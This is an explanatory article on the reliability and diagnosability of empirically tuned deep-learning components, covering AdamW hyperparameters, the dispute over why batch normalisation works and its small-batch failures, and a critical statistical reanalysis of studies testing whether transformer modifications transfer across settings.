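# Reliability and diagnosability of empirically tuned components in deep learning systems

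## What tuned components are and why their failures are hard to trace

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a network design, a body of data and a procedure that adjusts the numbers automatically. The full set of choices for one training run, covering architecture, optimizer, data and schedule, is its *recipe*.

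Theory settles some design choices in deep learning systems, but people made many others because they improved results in trials. An *empirically tuned component* is a part or setting of a training or serving system that was chosen this way, without an established explanation of why it works. Examples range from a whole normalisation layer to a single constant such as 0.999.

Choosing components by trial is ordinary engineering, and much of the field's progress depends on it. But a trial doesn't show which conditions a component needs, so engineers who move it to a bigger model or a smaller batch size cannot tell beforehand whether it will still work. If the results then get worse, they have little to help them find the cause.

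### The training loop

A network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights* (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's *activations*. A *loss* function then compares the network's final output with the right answer and returns a single number that is higher for worse outputs. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

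Training lowers the loss by repetition. The program draws a small sample of examples, a *batch* (or mini-batch), and averages the loss over it. It then computes the *gradient*, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An *optimizer* moves each weight against its gradient. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does only this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

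Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise. Most recipes therefore vary $\eta$ over the run according to a *schedule*, often a short warm-up followed by a slow decline. A *random seed* determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with somewhat different weights.

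Inside the network, *normalisation* layers rescale activations so that they neither grow nor shrink out of control on their way through many layers. *Softmax attention* is the mechanism in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that mixes information between words. For each word the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, against every other word in view, and softmax turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive shares that add up to one:

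$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Two words with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12, but with scores of 20 and 0, the first word gets all but a few billionths.

All of this arithmetic has finite precision. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Rounding also makes a long sum depend on the order of its terms, and the same code can give slightly different results on two machines.

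### AdamW and the numbers in it

Few large models train with plain SGD. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the default in many current frameworks is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built from an earlier optimizer called Adam. In the form now usual, step $t$ computes

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

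$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1} \right)$$

and does so for each weight separately. The running average $m$ smooths the direction of the gradient, over roughly the last ten steps if $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The running average $v$ tracks the gradient's squared size, over roughly the last thousand steps if $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Both start at zero and would be too small early on, which the division by $1-\beta^t$ corrects. Dividing $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ then gives every weight a step of similar length whatever the size of its gradient; at the first step, leaving $\epsilon$ aside, the ratio is exactly +1 or −1. The last term, *weight decay*, pulls each weight a little towards zero.

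The corrections follow from algebra, but practitioners use trials to choose the peak learning rate, the shape of the schedule $\eta_t$, the averaging constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the small constant $\epsilon$ and the decay strength $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm starts with a learning rate of 0.001, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. For $\lambda$, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for language models, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives a value ten times smaller, 0.01, as the common choice in practice.

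The symbol $\lambda$ also has two meanings. The 2017 algorithm multiplies the decay term by the schedule but not by the base learning rate. The current form, which *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) also uses, multiplies it by the whole learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the current form shrinks each weight by one part in ten thousand per step, while the original form, with its schedule multiplier at 1, shrinks it by a tenth. Someone who copies $\lambda$ between codebases that use the same optimizer name can therefore get a decay rate that is off by a factor of a thousand.

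AdamW is also a fair example of how a method can be developed and adopted independently of the theory that explains it. Loshchilov and Hutter gave a clear argument for their change, but they learned of part of the theoretical support they cite, Laurence Aitchison's derivation from Bayesian filtering, only after posting a first version. Adam came with a convergence proof that other researchers later found to be wrong, as Lipton and Steinhardt recount in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). AdamW, which is based on Adam, still became a default despite the error, so presumably few people had adopted Adam for its proof.

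### Reliability, diagnosability and the search for a cause

*Reliability* is how consistently a component does its job across seeds, scales, codebases and tasks. *Diagnosability* is how easily engineers can trace a failure to its cause, so that they can fix the cause and check that the fix worked. A component can be reliable even if nobody understands why it works, and one that often fails can be easy to diagnose if the reason is clear from its formula.

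Tuned components fail in three ways that call for different responses. A component can stop working when conditions change, as when a layer that needs large batches is given a small one. It can work for a different reason than the accepted one, which does no harm until someone relies on the accepted reason to make a prediction or a repair. Or it can make the result worse while the run looks healthy, like a bug that raises no error message.

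Failures in tuned components are hard to trace, partly because the components interact. Loshchilov and Hutter showed this for SGD with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that many libraries then called weight decay. When the penalty is part of the loss, the learning rate multiplies it too, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the pull towards zero. In their plot of test error against the two settings, the good combinations lay along a diagonal, and from some points on it, changing either setting alone made results worse while changing both improved them. An engineer who raised only the learning rate and saw the error rise could easily blame the larger steps when the stronger decay was the cause. Separating weight decay from the learning rate made their best values much less dependent on each other and improved Adam's test error on image tasks by 15% in relative terms. The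 best decay still depended on the number of training steps.

Faults can also go unnoticed because the network compensates for them. The optimizer adjusts all the weights together, so if one layer produces distorted values, later weights can shift to correct for them, at least partly. Training then finishes with a slightly worse model, where a conventional program might have crashed. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) describes BatchNorm choices that "silently degrade model performance" in this way, so that the model still trains but is less accurate than it could have been.

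The loss is of little help in tracing these failures because it averages over all examples. If every example has the same loss and a fault doubles it on one in a hundred, the average rises by 1%. A different seed or a slightly different learning rate might also raise it by that much, so the rise alone doesn't reveal the cause.

The direct way to test a component's effect is an *ablation*, which means removing the component, retraining the model and comparing the results. Ten components that may interact can be included or removed in 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs a training run, preferably several with different seeds. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize the field for skipping ablations but concede that limited computing resources can make them impractical. For the largest models, even one rerun may take more compute than a team can spare to investigate a cause.

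### Batch normalisation and the dispute over its explanation

Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, is the best-studied case, and it has shown all three kinds of failure. It became close to universal in image networks within a few years, and Ali Rahimi made it a central example in his 2017 talk comparing machine learning to alchemy, as the reviewer CodyWild recounts on the site ShortScience. For one feature of one layer, take the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that the feature has across a batch. BatchNorm computes

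$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu_B)^2$$

$$y_i = \gamma\, \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The fraction gives the feature mean zero and variance one over the batch. Training then sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which restore whatever scale and offset the network needs. Unlike most operations in a network, batch normalization makes the output for an example depend on the other examples in its batch.

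Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and explained its effect by what they called *internal covariate shift*. Every update to the early layers changes the distribution of values that reaches the later ones, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. They argued that this forces engineers to use low learning rates and careful initialisation, and that holding the mean and variance steady speeds up training.

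Lipton and Steinhardt objected that this explanation was too imprecise to be true or false. The original paper describes a change in distribution but doesn't say how to measure it. The term "covariate shift" also fits poorly, because in statistics it means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Other authors nevertheless repeated the explanation as established fact.

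Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the claim that BatchNorm works by keeping layer inputs steady. They trained VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images. Without the usual artificial variation of the training images, it reached 83% test accuracy with BatchNorm and 80% without. They then deliberately reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after each BatchNorm layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and non-unit variance, and its distribution changed at every step. If steady inputs were what made BatchNorm work, this noise should have removed the benefit.

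The noisy BatchNorm network trained almost as well as the ordinary BatchNorm network and clearly better than the plain network, which had no BatchNorm, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

Mean and variance may be the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried another. They computed a layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it, and used the difference to measure how much the updates had forced that layer to adjust. By this measure, the BatchNorm networks had about as much shift as the others, or more. In a 25-layer network with no non-linear functions, the gradient barely changed without BatchNorm, but with it the gradients before and after were nearly unrelated. They also tried scaling by other norms. The resulting networks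 had larger distribution shifts than networks with no normalisation, and still trained about as well as those with BatchNorm.

These experiments are small and do not rule out a weaker version of the idea. The plain network's collapse under noise shows that BatchNorm makes a network tolerant of shift, perhaps because each BatchNorm layer partly removes the distortion from earlier layers. But the popular claim that steadier inputs cause the faster training does not fit well with a network that trains faster despite less steady inputs. The noise test is also a controlled example of a network absorbing a fault, since the experimenters deliberately corrupted the activations and the training curve barely changed.

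Santurkar and colleagues proposed that BatchNorm helps by making the loss landscape smoother, rather than by reducing internal covariate shift. In a smoother landscape, the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step and training can use larger learning rates. They measured how much the gradient changed along its own direction and found that networks with and without BatchNorm differed by nearly two orders of magnitude, mostly early in training. They also proved bounds for a single added BatchNorm layer.

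*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) complicates this account. Cohen and colleagues tracked *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. In a quadratic bowl with curvature $s$, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta s$, so once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. They found that training drives sharpness up to about $2/\eta$ and holds it there with or without BatchNorm, so smoothness along the training path depends on the learning rate in both cases.

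Cohen and colleagues then re-examined the 2018 evidence from Santurkar and colleagues. In one figure, the learning rate was 0.1 and the measured smoothness of both networks was about 20, which is $2/0.1$. In another, for the linear network, Santurkar and colleagues had measured how much the gradient changed over a distance 30 times longer than the optimizer's steps. Over the actual step length, the difference disappeared. Cohen and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that BatchNorm improves smoothness along the path of training. In their own test, they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained on all of them as a single batch, so the result may not hold for every ordinary run. The networks with BatchNorm still trained faster at each learning rate. Cohen and colleagues allow that the longer-distance result may explain why BatchNorm tolerates large steps, which would preserve the more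 useful part of the smoothing account.

A smaller claim is also disputed. Santurkar and colleagues included a lemma stating that BatchNorm leads to a favourable initialization, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) directly contradicts it.

Teaching texts disagree about why BatchNorm works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents it as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) gives the noise result and the smoothing account as the current view. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the two explanations as complementary and smoothing as the more testable one. Smoothing is indeed more testable, but the 2021 test found evidence against an important part of it. More than a decade after BatchNorm was introduced, there is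 good evidence that it helps training, but the reason is unsettled.

### Small batches and stored averages

We can predict one of BatchNorm's failures from its formula without settling that dispute. The batch mean $\mu_B$ is an estimate from a sample, and the standard error of a mean over $n$ independent examples is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 32 examples that is about 0.18 standard deviations. With 2 it is about 0.71, so the mean that the layer subtracts is typically wrong by most of a standard deviation. The problem is worse in a layer with one value per example. Two values $a$ and $b$ have mean $(a+b)/2$ and standard deviation $|a-b|/2$, so normalisation turns the larger into +1 and the smaller into −1 whatever they were. Image layers also average over the positions in each picture, which helps, but less than the same number of independent examples would, because neighbouring positions are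 strongly correlated. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) plots the statistics for a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and those from 2 examples vary widely around those from 32.

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, measured the effect on ResNet-50 using ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million labelled pictures. They varied the number of images on each processor, which is the batch BatchNorm uses to compute its statistics, and compared BatchNorm with their own layer, which computes its statistics within each image.

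| Images per processor | Error with BatchNorm | Error with Group Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

*Batch Group Normalization* (2020) reproduces the failure, reporting 66.5% accuracy (33.5% error) for BatchNorm with a batch size of 2. The failure mattered in practice because object detectors process large images and often have memory for only one or two per processor.

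Wu and He put the loss of accuracy down to inaccurate batch statistics. That is right as far as it goes, but inaccurate statistics can do harm in two places. They make training noisy. They also open a gap between training and use. A deployed model may receive one picture at a time and has no batch to average over, so BatchNorm switches to stored averages that it collected during training:

$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \rho\, \mu_{\text{stored}} + (1-\rho)\, \mu_B$$

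with a similar rule for the variance and $\rho$, another tuned number, at 0.9 in one of Wu and Johnson's experiments. The weights have adapted to one set of statistics, and the finished model runs on another. Group Normalization removes both the noise and the gap, which means that its success cannot show which of them was to blame.

Wu and Johnson separated the effect of switching statistics between training and testing from the effect of poor training. With a normalisation batch of 2, their ResNet-50 had an error of 35.5%, against 23.5% with precise statistics and a batch of 32. Re-estimating the stored averages more carefully, without changing the trained weights, reduced the error by 3.5 points. Normalising with batch statistics at test time reduced it by about another 6.5. The two gains come from runs with different total batch sizes, so their sum is approximate, but most of the 12-point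 loss seems to have come from the switch between statistics, and little from poor training. Testing with batch statistics is usually not a legitimate fix, because a picture's label would then depend on the other pictures in its batch. Freezing the statistics for the last 20 of 100 epochs (passes through the data) avoids this problem and reduced the error to 25.2%.

The stored averages can be inaccurate even when batches are large, because they mix in values from earlier versions of the network and lag behind when the weights change quickly. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50 with 8,192 images per step, 32 on each processor. After 30 epochs, the same weights gave a validation error of 52.8% with the stored averages and 39.4% with freshly computed ones. An engineer who saw only the first figure would probably suspect the learning rate. By epoch 100 the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%, so the fault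 corrects itself by the end of a normal run and is easy to miss. Recomputing the averages takes between 1,000 and 10,000 images, and doing so every epoch adds about 0.5% to the computation needed for training.

Some cases do not correct themselves. RetinaNet, an object detector, applies one group of layers, its head, to an image's features at five resolutions. The obvious way to add BatchNorm to the head normalises each resolution separately in training, because the head runs on each in turn, but stores one set of averages for all five, because the layer is shared. Wu and Johnson measured an average precision (a detection score, higher is better) of 34.1 for this version, 39.1 when the statistics matched between training and use, and 38.7 with no normalisation in the head. The reverse mismatch scored 2.1, low enough for anyone to recognise a bug. A score of 34.1 could be mistaken for evidence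 that normalisation does not suit detectors. According to Wu and Johnson, the popular RetinaNet baselines leave BatchNorm out of the head because it is so hard to use correctly there.

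## Testing whether an architectural change helps beyond its original setting

The benefit of most proposed changes to the transformer is in doubt, unlike that of BatchNorm, which clearly helps training even though researchers disagree about why. Inventors usually compare a change with a baseline they trained themselves, in their own code and on tasks they chose. Any gain they measure may come from the change, or from a weak baseline, extra tuning or a lucky seed.

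### How a controlled comparison works

A tester implements every variant in one codebase and trains them all with the same recipe, so that they differ only in the component under study. The tester also trains the baseline with several random seeds to measure the *noise floor*, the spread of results that chance produces when nothing else changes. If a variant beats the baseline by less than this spread, the improvement may be due to chance.

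Testing more variants makes it more likely that one will look better by luck. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change had no effect, and results with p below 0.05 are conventionally called significant. If a tester tries 19 useless changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests.

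The tester should also repeat the comparison with larger models and score the trained models on tasks, since a lower loss does not always mean better answers. Together, these checks multiply the number of training runs, and even careful studies do some of them only partially.

### The 2021 comparison of more than 40 changes

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, Mesh TensorFlow. Their baseline had 223 million parameters (adjustable weights), with one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also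 trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

They ran every variant five times for the first eighth of training to measure how much the loss varied between runs. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. They did not repeat the fine-tuning in this way, so they have no comparable estimate of the variation in task scores.

Most changes did not help, and those that did were mostly small. SwiGLU and GeGLU, which replace the simple non-linear function inside a layer with a product of two terms, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to about 1.79 without slowing the model. RMS normalisation, a simpler version of the baseline's normalisation layer, lowered the loss to 1.821 and made the model faster. Other successful changes added parameters or computation, such as a mixture of softmaxes, which made the model almost 40% slower. Researchers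 had developed the remaining successful changes in Mesh TensorFlow itself.

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the many failures. They thought it unlikely that their codebase was too unusual, because one of the Transformer's original developers had created its implementation and it had produced state-of-the-art results. They also doubted that their choice of tasks was the cause, because the tasks covered most common uses. To check for coding errors, they wrote to the researchers who had proposed 12 of the techniques, and all six who replied confirmed the reimplementation. They thought a lack of tuning was unlikely to be the cause, for reasons discussed below. They favoured the fifth explanation, that changes to the Transformer often don't carry over between implementations and applications.

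This restates the result more than it explains it, since it doesn't identify which details a given change depends on. The success of in-house changes does suggest that such details matter, but two of those changes, mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, also had far more parameters than the baseline. Still, the test identified some lasting improvements. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are both part of the standard design that the next large comparison used as its baseline.

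### A repeat with newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test on newer proposals. They describe the 2021 study as a single-seed comparison of pre-training perplexity (another way of expressing the loss), but that study also included five short repeats and fine-tuned tasks. They improve on it by using larger models, a noise floor for task scores and a formal correction for the number of tests. They count 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, so they tested 19 changes, three of which are combinations.

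Every 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same schedule, using AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1. No settings were tuned for individual methods. The main measure was average accuracy over 12 standard benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

Three baseline runs scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.00208. Zhao and colleagues also ran two of the changes with three seeds each: QK-Norm, which normalises the vectors whose products are the attention scores, and Softpick, which replaces softmax with a function that can give words a weight of exactly zero. They ran the other 17 changes once each. According to the paper's methods section, the seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but according to its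 appendix, the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor doesn't include variation from data order.

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. After the Bonferroni correction, Zhao and colleagues still found significant improvements from two changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, and significant harm from five.

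Softmax-Cap, one of the 19 changes, clips attention scores that go beyond ±50. Scores almost never get that large in these models, so the network is practically the baseline, yet it scored 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline mean. A difference of 0.002 or 0.003 in average accuracy therefore means little here.

### How much of the evidence survives a stricter test

HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation layers, scored 0.4896 in its single run. Its distance from the baseline is

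$$z = \frac{0.4896 - 0.4829}{0.00208} \approx 3.2$$

If the mean were exactly 0.4829 and the standard deviation exactly 0.00208, a result at least this far from the mean in either direction would have a probability of about 0.0014. Multiplying by 19 gives 0.027, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. But the mean and standard deviation are both estimates from only three runs. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.001 to 0.013, or from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

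A t-test allows for this uncertainty. Comparing one run with three, and leaving two degrees of freedom for the spread, it gives

$$t = \frac{0.0067}{0.00208\,\sqrt{1 + 1/3}} \approx 2.8, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 2}} \approx 0.11$$

So HybridNorm's gain is not significant even before correction. If all methods vary equally, pooling the three sets of repeated runs gives a better estimate of the spread. That lowers p to about 0.013, but the correction raises it to 0.24.

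The evidence for Softpick is stronger. Its three runs scored 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931, so even the worst beat the best baseline run. Zhao and colleagues' own test on the three seeds gives p = 0.0053, which a correction that multiplies it by 19 raises to about 0.10. Using the spread pooled across methods instead, the corrected p-value is about 0.01. The gain is probably real, but it is less than one percentage point, and it is significant after correction only if all methods vary equally.

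The table compares the published corrected p-values with those from the t-tests for Softpick, HybridNorm, QK-Norm and the five harms that remained significant after the original correction. The t-tests use all three seeds for Softpick and QK-Norm and the single available run for the others.

| Change | Average accuracy | Standard deviations from baseline | Corrected p, Zhao and colleagues | Corrected p, t-test |
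|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.4922 | +4.5 | 0.00015 | 0.10 |
| HybridNorm | 0.4896 | +3.2 | 0.027 | 1.00 |
| QK-Norm | 0.4882 | +2.5 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| LayerScale | 0.4738 | −4.4 | 0.00018 | 1.00 |
| HyperConnections | 0.4626 | −9.8 | below 0.0000001 | 0.26 |
| AttnRes | 0.4218 | −29.5 | below 0.0000001 | 0.03 |
| SSMax | 0.4208 | −29.9 | below 0.0000001 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid Attention | 0.3217 | −77.7 | below 0.0000001 | 0.004 |

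The three largest harms pass even the stricter test, but none of the improvements do. With the pooled spread, HyperConnections and Softpick are the only improvements that pass.

Two further checks by Zhao and colleagues add little. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the three baseline scores, but three values can produce only ten different averages, all between 0.4815 and 0.4853. They also combined separate tests on the 12 tasks as if the tasks were independent. If task scores are positively correlated, this makes the combined p-value too small, because 12 correlated scores contain less information than 12 independent ones. Zhao and colleagues wrongly call the result conservative in that case.

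Four of the changes that improved results had been run only once, and the natural remedy would have been to run more seeds. Zhao and colleagues estimated that two more runs of each, eight 1.2B runs in total, would exceed their budget. A 1.2B run used one eight-accelerator machine for about 16 hours, and a 3B run used two machines for about three days, so the eight extra runs would have taken slightly less machine time than one of their 3B runs.

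### What changed at 3 billion parameters

For the second scale, Zhao and colleagues enlarged the network from 24 to 28 layers and widened it by half, keeping the rest of the recipe. Of the 13 configurations they tried, ten finished: the baseline, seven promising changes, and two that had failed badly at 1.2B.

All seven promising changes beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, and the two failures remained far below it, Sigmoid Attention by 18 points and AttnRes by nearly 7. However, every comparison uses the same single baseline run, so a low score on that run would inflate all seven gains. All seven were larger than at 1.2B, but even the smallest is more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2B, so a low baseline would probably not account for all of it.

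The order of the seven changed a good deal between 1.2B and 3B. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU that had been within the noise at 1.2B rose to first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two scales, but recomputing it from their published scores gives −0.43. With seven items, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the 1.2B ranking is not a usable guide to the 3B ranking. The direction of an effect carried over much better than its rank.

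The remaining three configurations diverged. SSMax and HyperConnections had already done badly at 1.2B, and each had one 3B run. SSMax's gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, rose from 27 to 1,578 over 1,800 steps before the values became invalid at step 5,800. HyperConnections failed at step 18,300, after more than 3,000 steps of repeated large spikes in its gradient norm.

HybridNorm's failure was surprising because it was one of only two improvements at 1.2B by the study's own test. Zhao and colleagues reran it with three seeds, and the runs failed at steps 3,500, 2,900 and 2,800. Most current transformers normalise the input of each block and then add the block's output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. HybridNorm does this for attention but normalises after the addition in the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. Earlier research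 had linked normalisation after the addition to growing activations in deep networks, and Zhao and colleagues name this as the cause of the failures.

The three seeds show that the failure is repeatable under this recipe, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Just before the failures, the gradient norm was 0.18 to 0.19, the same as in the healthy baseline run. In two of the three runs, it went straight from there to an invalid value in a log kept every 100 steps. This fits the proposed mechanism but would also fit others. Logging the size of each layer's activations would have tested the explanation directly.

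Zhao and colleagues also looked for a hardware fault by retraining the 1.2B baseline on a different make of accelerator. Average accuracy differed by only 0.0001, although scores on individual tasks changed by up to 2.9 points, some rising and others falling. They did not rerun the three diverging 3B models there, so the check is evidence against a general fault in the platform but does not rule out a hardware fault in those runs.

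### When the loss and the tasks disagree

In the 2021 study, a lower loss mostly went with better task scores. The rank correlation was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, the language-understanding benchmark, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for question answering. One striking exception was *transparent attention*, which adds weighted connections between the layers that read the input. Its final loss was only 2% above the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.7 for the baseline. Its translation score, from a model trained without the general text, was slightly better than the baseline's. A tester with only the loss and the translation score would have had little reason to reject it.

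Zhao and colleagues found an even wider gap for two changes to attention. *Sigmoid Attention* weighs each word separately, whereas softmax divides a fixed total among all the words in view. *SSMax* keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a learned number and by the logarithm of the sequence length. *AttnRes*, included for comparison, replaces the running total between layers with a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs.

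| Model at 1.2B | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 0.488 |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 0.492 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 0.483 |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 0.322 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 0.421 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 0.422 |

Sigmoid Attention and SSMax raised the loss by only 2% to 3%, but accuracy fell by 16 points with Sigmoid Attention and 6 points with SSMax. AttnRes ended with nearly the same accuracy as SSMax, although it raised the loss more than four times as much.

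Ranking by loss would have placed Sigmoid Attention and SSMax behind the baseline, but it would have badly understated the damage. Two baseline runs on different hardware differed in loss by 0.015, and the losses of Sigmoid Attention and SSMax were higher than the baseline's by about four and five times that amount. Zhao and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they argue that such a ranking would have missed both failures. Loss would also have been little help in finding improvements, because QK-Norm and Softpick beat the baseline by less than the difference between the two baseline runs.

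The proposed explanation is that these models can no longer concentrate attention on a single word. The clearest sign is LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, where Sigmoid Attention fell from 0.42 to nearly zero. However, the task-by-task account does not match the averages. Zhao and colleagues put the loss on each of the other 11 tasks at 0.03 to 0.08. Even if every one of them lost 0.08, the average drop would be

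$$\frac{0.42 + 11 \times 0.08}{12} \approx 0.11,$$

well short of the reported 0.16. For SSMax they describe drops of 0.014 to 0.025 on nearly every task and no large drop on any, which cannot average 0.062. Either the breakdown or the averages must contain an error.

A more mundane cause may be a mismatch in the sequence length used by the formulas. Sigmoid Attention, as implemented here, divides each weight by the sequence length, and SSMax multiplies each score by the logarithm of that length. Training and validation used sequences of 1,024 tokens, while many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the evaluation code used the question's length instead, Sigmoid Attention's weights in a 100-token question would be about ten times larger than at the same positions in training, and SSMax's scores would be a third smaller. The validation loss would remain normal while the task scores collapsed,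 much as BatchNorm fails when its statistics differ between training and use.

This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the gap appeared in these two methods and not in AttnRes, which has no such dependence on length. Measuring the loss on short sequences would show whether it is right. If it is, the 6 and 16 points result from a fault in the setup and are weak evidence about either kind of attention. The case for testing on tasks would be just as strong, since the loss on full-length sequences would have hidden the fault.

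### Whether a fixed recipe is fair

The main objection to both studies is that they tuned nothing for the new methods. Practitioners developed the standard training recipe on standard transformers, so it favors the baseline over a change that needs a smaller learning rate or a longer warm-up.

Zhao and colleagues reply that if each method were tuned separately, one could win because more effort went into tuning it, which is the problem they wanted to remove. They add that Softpick and QK-Norm improved on the baseline without any tuning. Narang and colleagues had argued that a useful change should not depend much on tuning, and that if it did, a few of their many variants should have happened to work well with the shared settings.

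Narang and colleagues also tried tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Only two of 25 configurations beat the first attempt, which Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence that tuning would not make failed changes succeed. Yet the best configuration lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing more than 60% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182, partly by making the model slightly larger. An improvement of that size could put a change that began closer to the baseline ahead of it. Narang and colleagues also broke their own rule by switching to the Adam optimizer for the Rezero and Fixup variants, because the usual optimizer gave much worse results.

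The objection is probably strongest for LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so every block contributes almost nothing at first. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that such a network may not catch up within 23 billion tokens when trained with a recipe made for ordinary transformers. They also note that the original gains reported for LayerScale came from settings tuned together with its starting value.

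Testing with a fixed recipe shows whether an engineer can drop the change into an existing system and expect a benefit. It cannot show whether the change at its best beats the baseline at its best. That would require tuning both equally, an issue that also arises when researchers compare optimizers. The same limit applies to HybridNorm's failure at 3B, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. HybridNorm failed with this particular recipe, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

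### Whether the tests used the original methods

A reimplementation can also fail, or succeed, because it is a different method. The Softpick result is an example. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, defined the weight for a score $x_i$ as

$$\frac{\max(e^{x_i} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j} - 1|}$$

Zhao and colleagues instead computed ordinary softmax over $n$ words, subtracted $1/n$ and set negative results to zero:

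$$\max\!\left(\text{softmax}(x)_i - \tfrac{1}{n},\, 0\right)$$

For two words with scores of 2 and 0, the original gives weights of 1 and 0, and the version in the 2026 study gives 0.38 and 0. With scores of −1 and −3, which have the same gap, the original gives 0 and 0, while the 2026 version still gives 0.38 and 0.

The difference matters because the original method is meant to let an attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, switch off when nothing in the input is relevant to it. Softmax weights must add up to one, so such a head still has to put weight somewhere, often on the first token, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested gives all zeros only when all the scores are equal.

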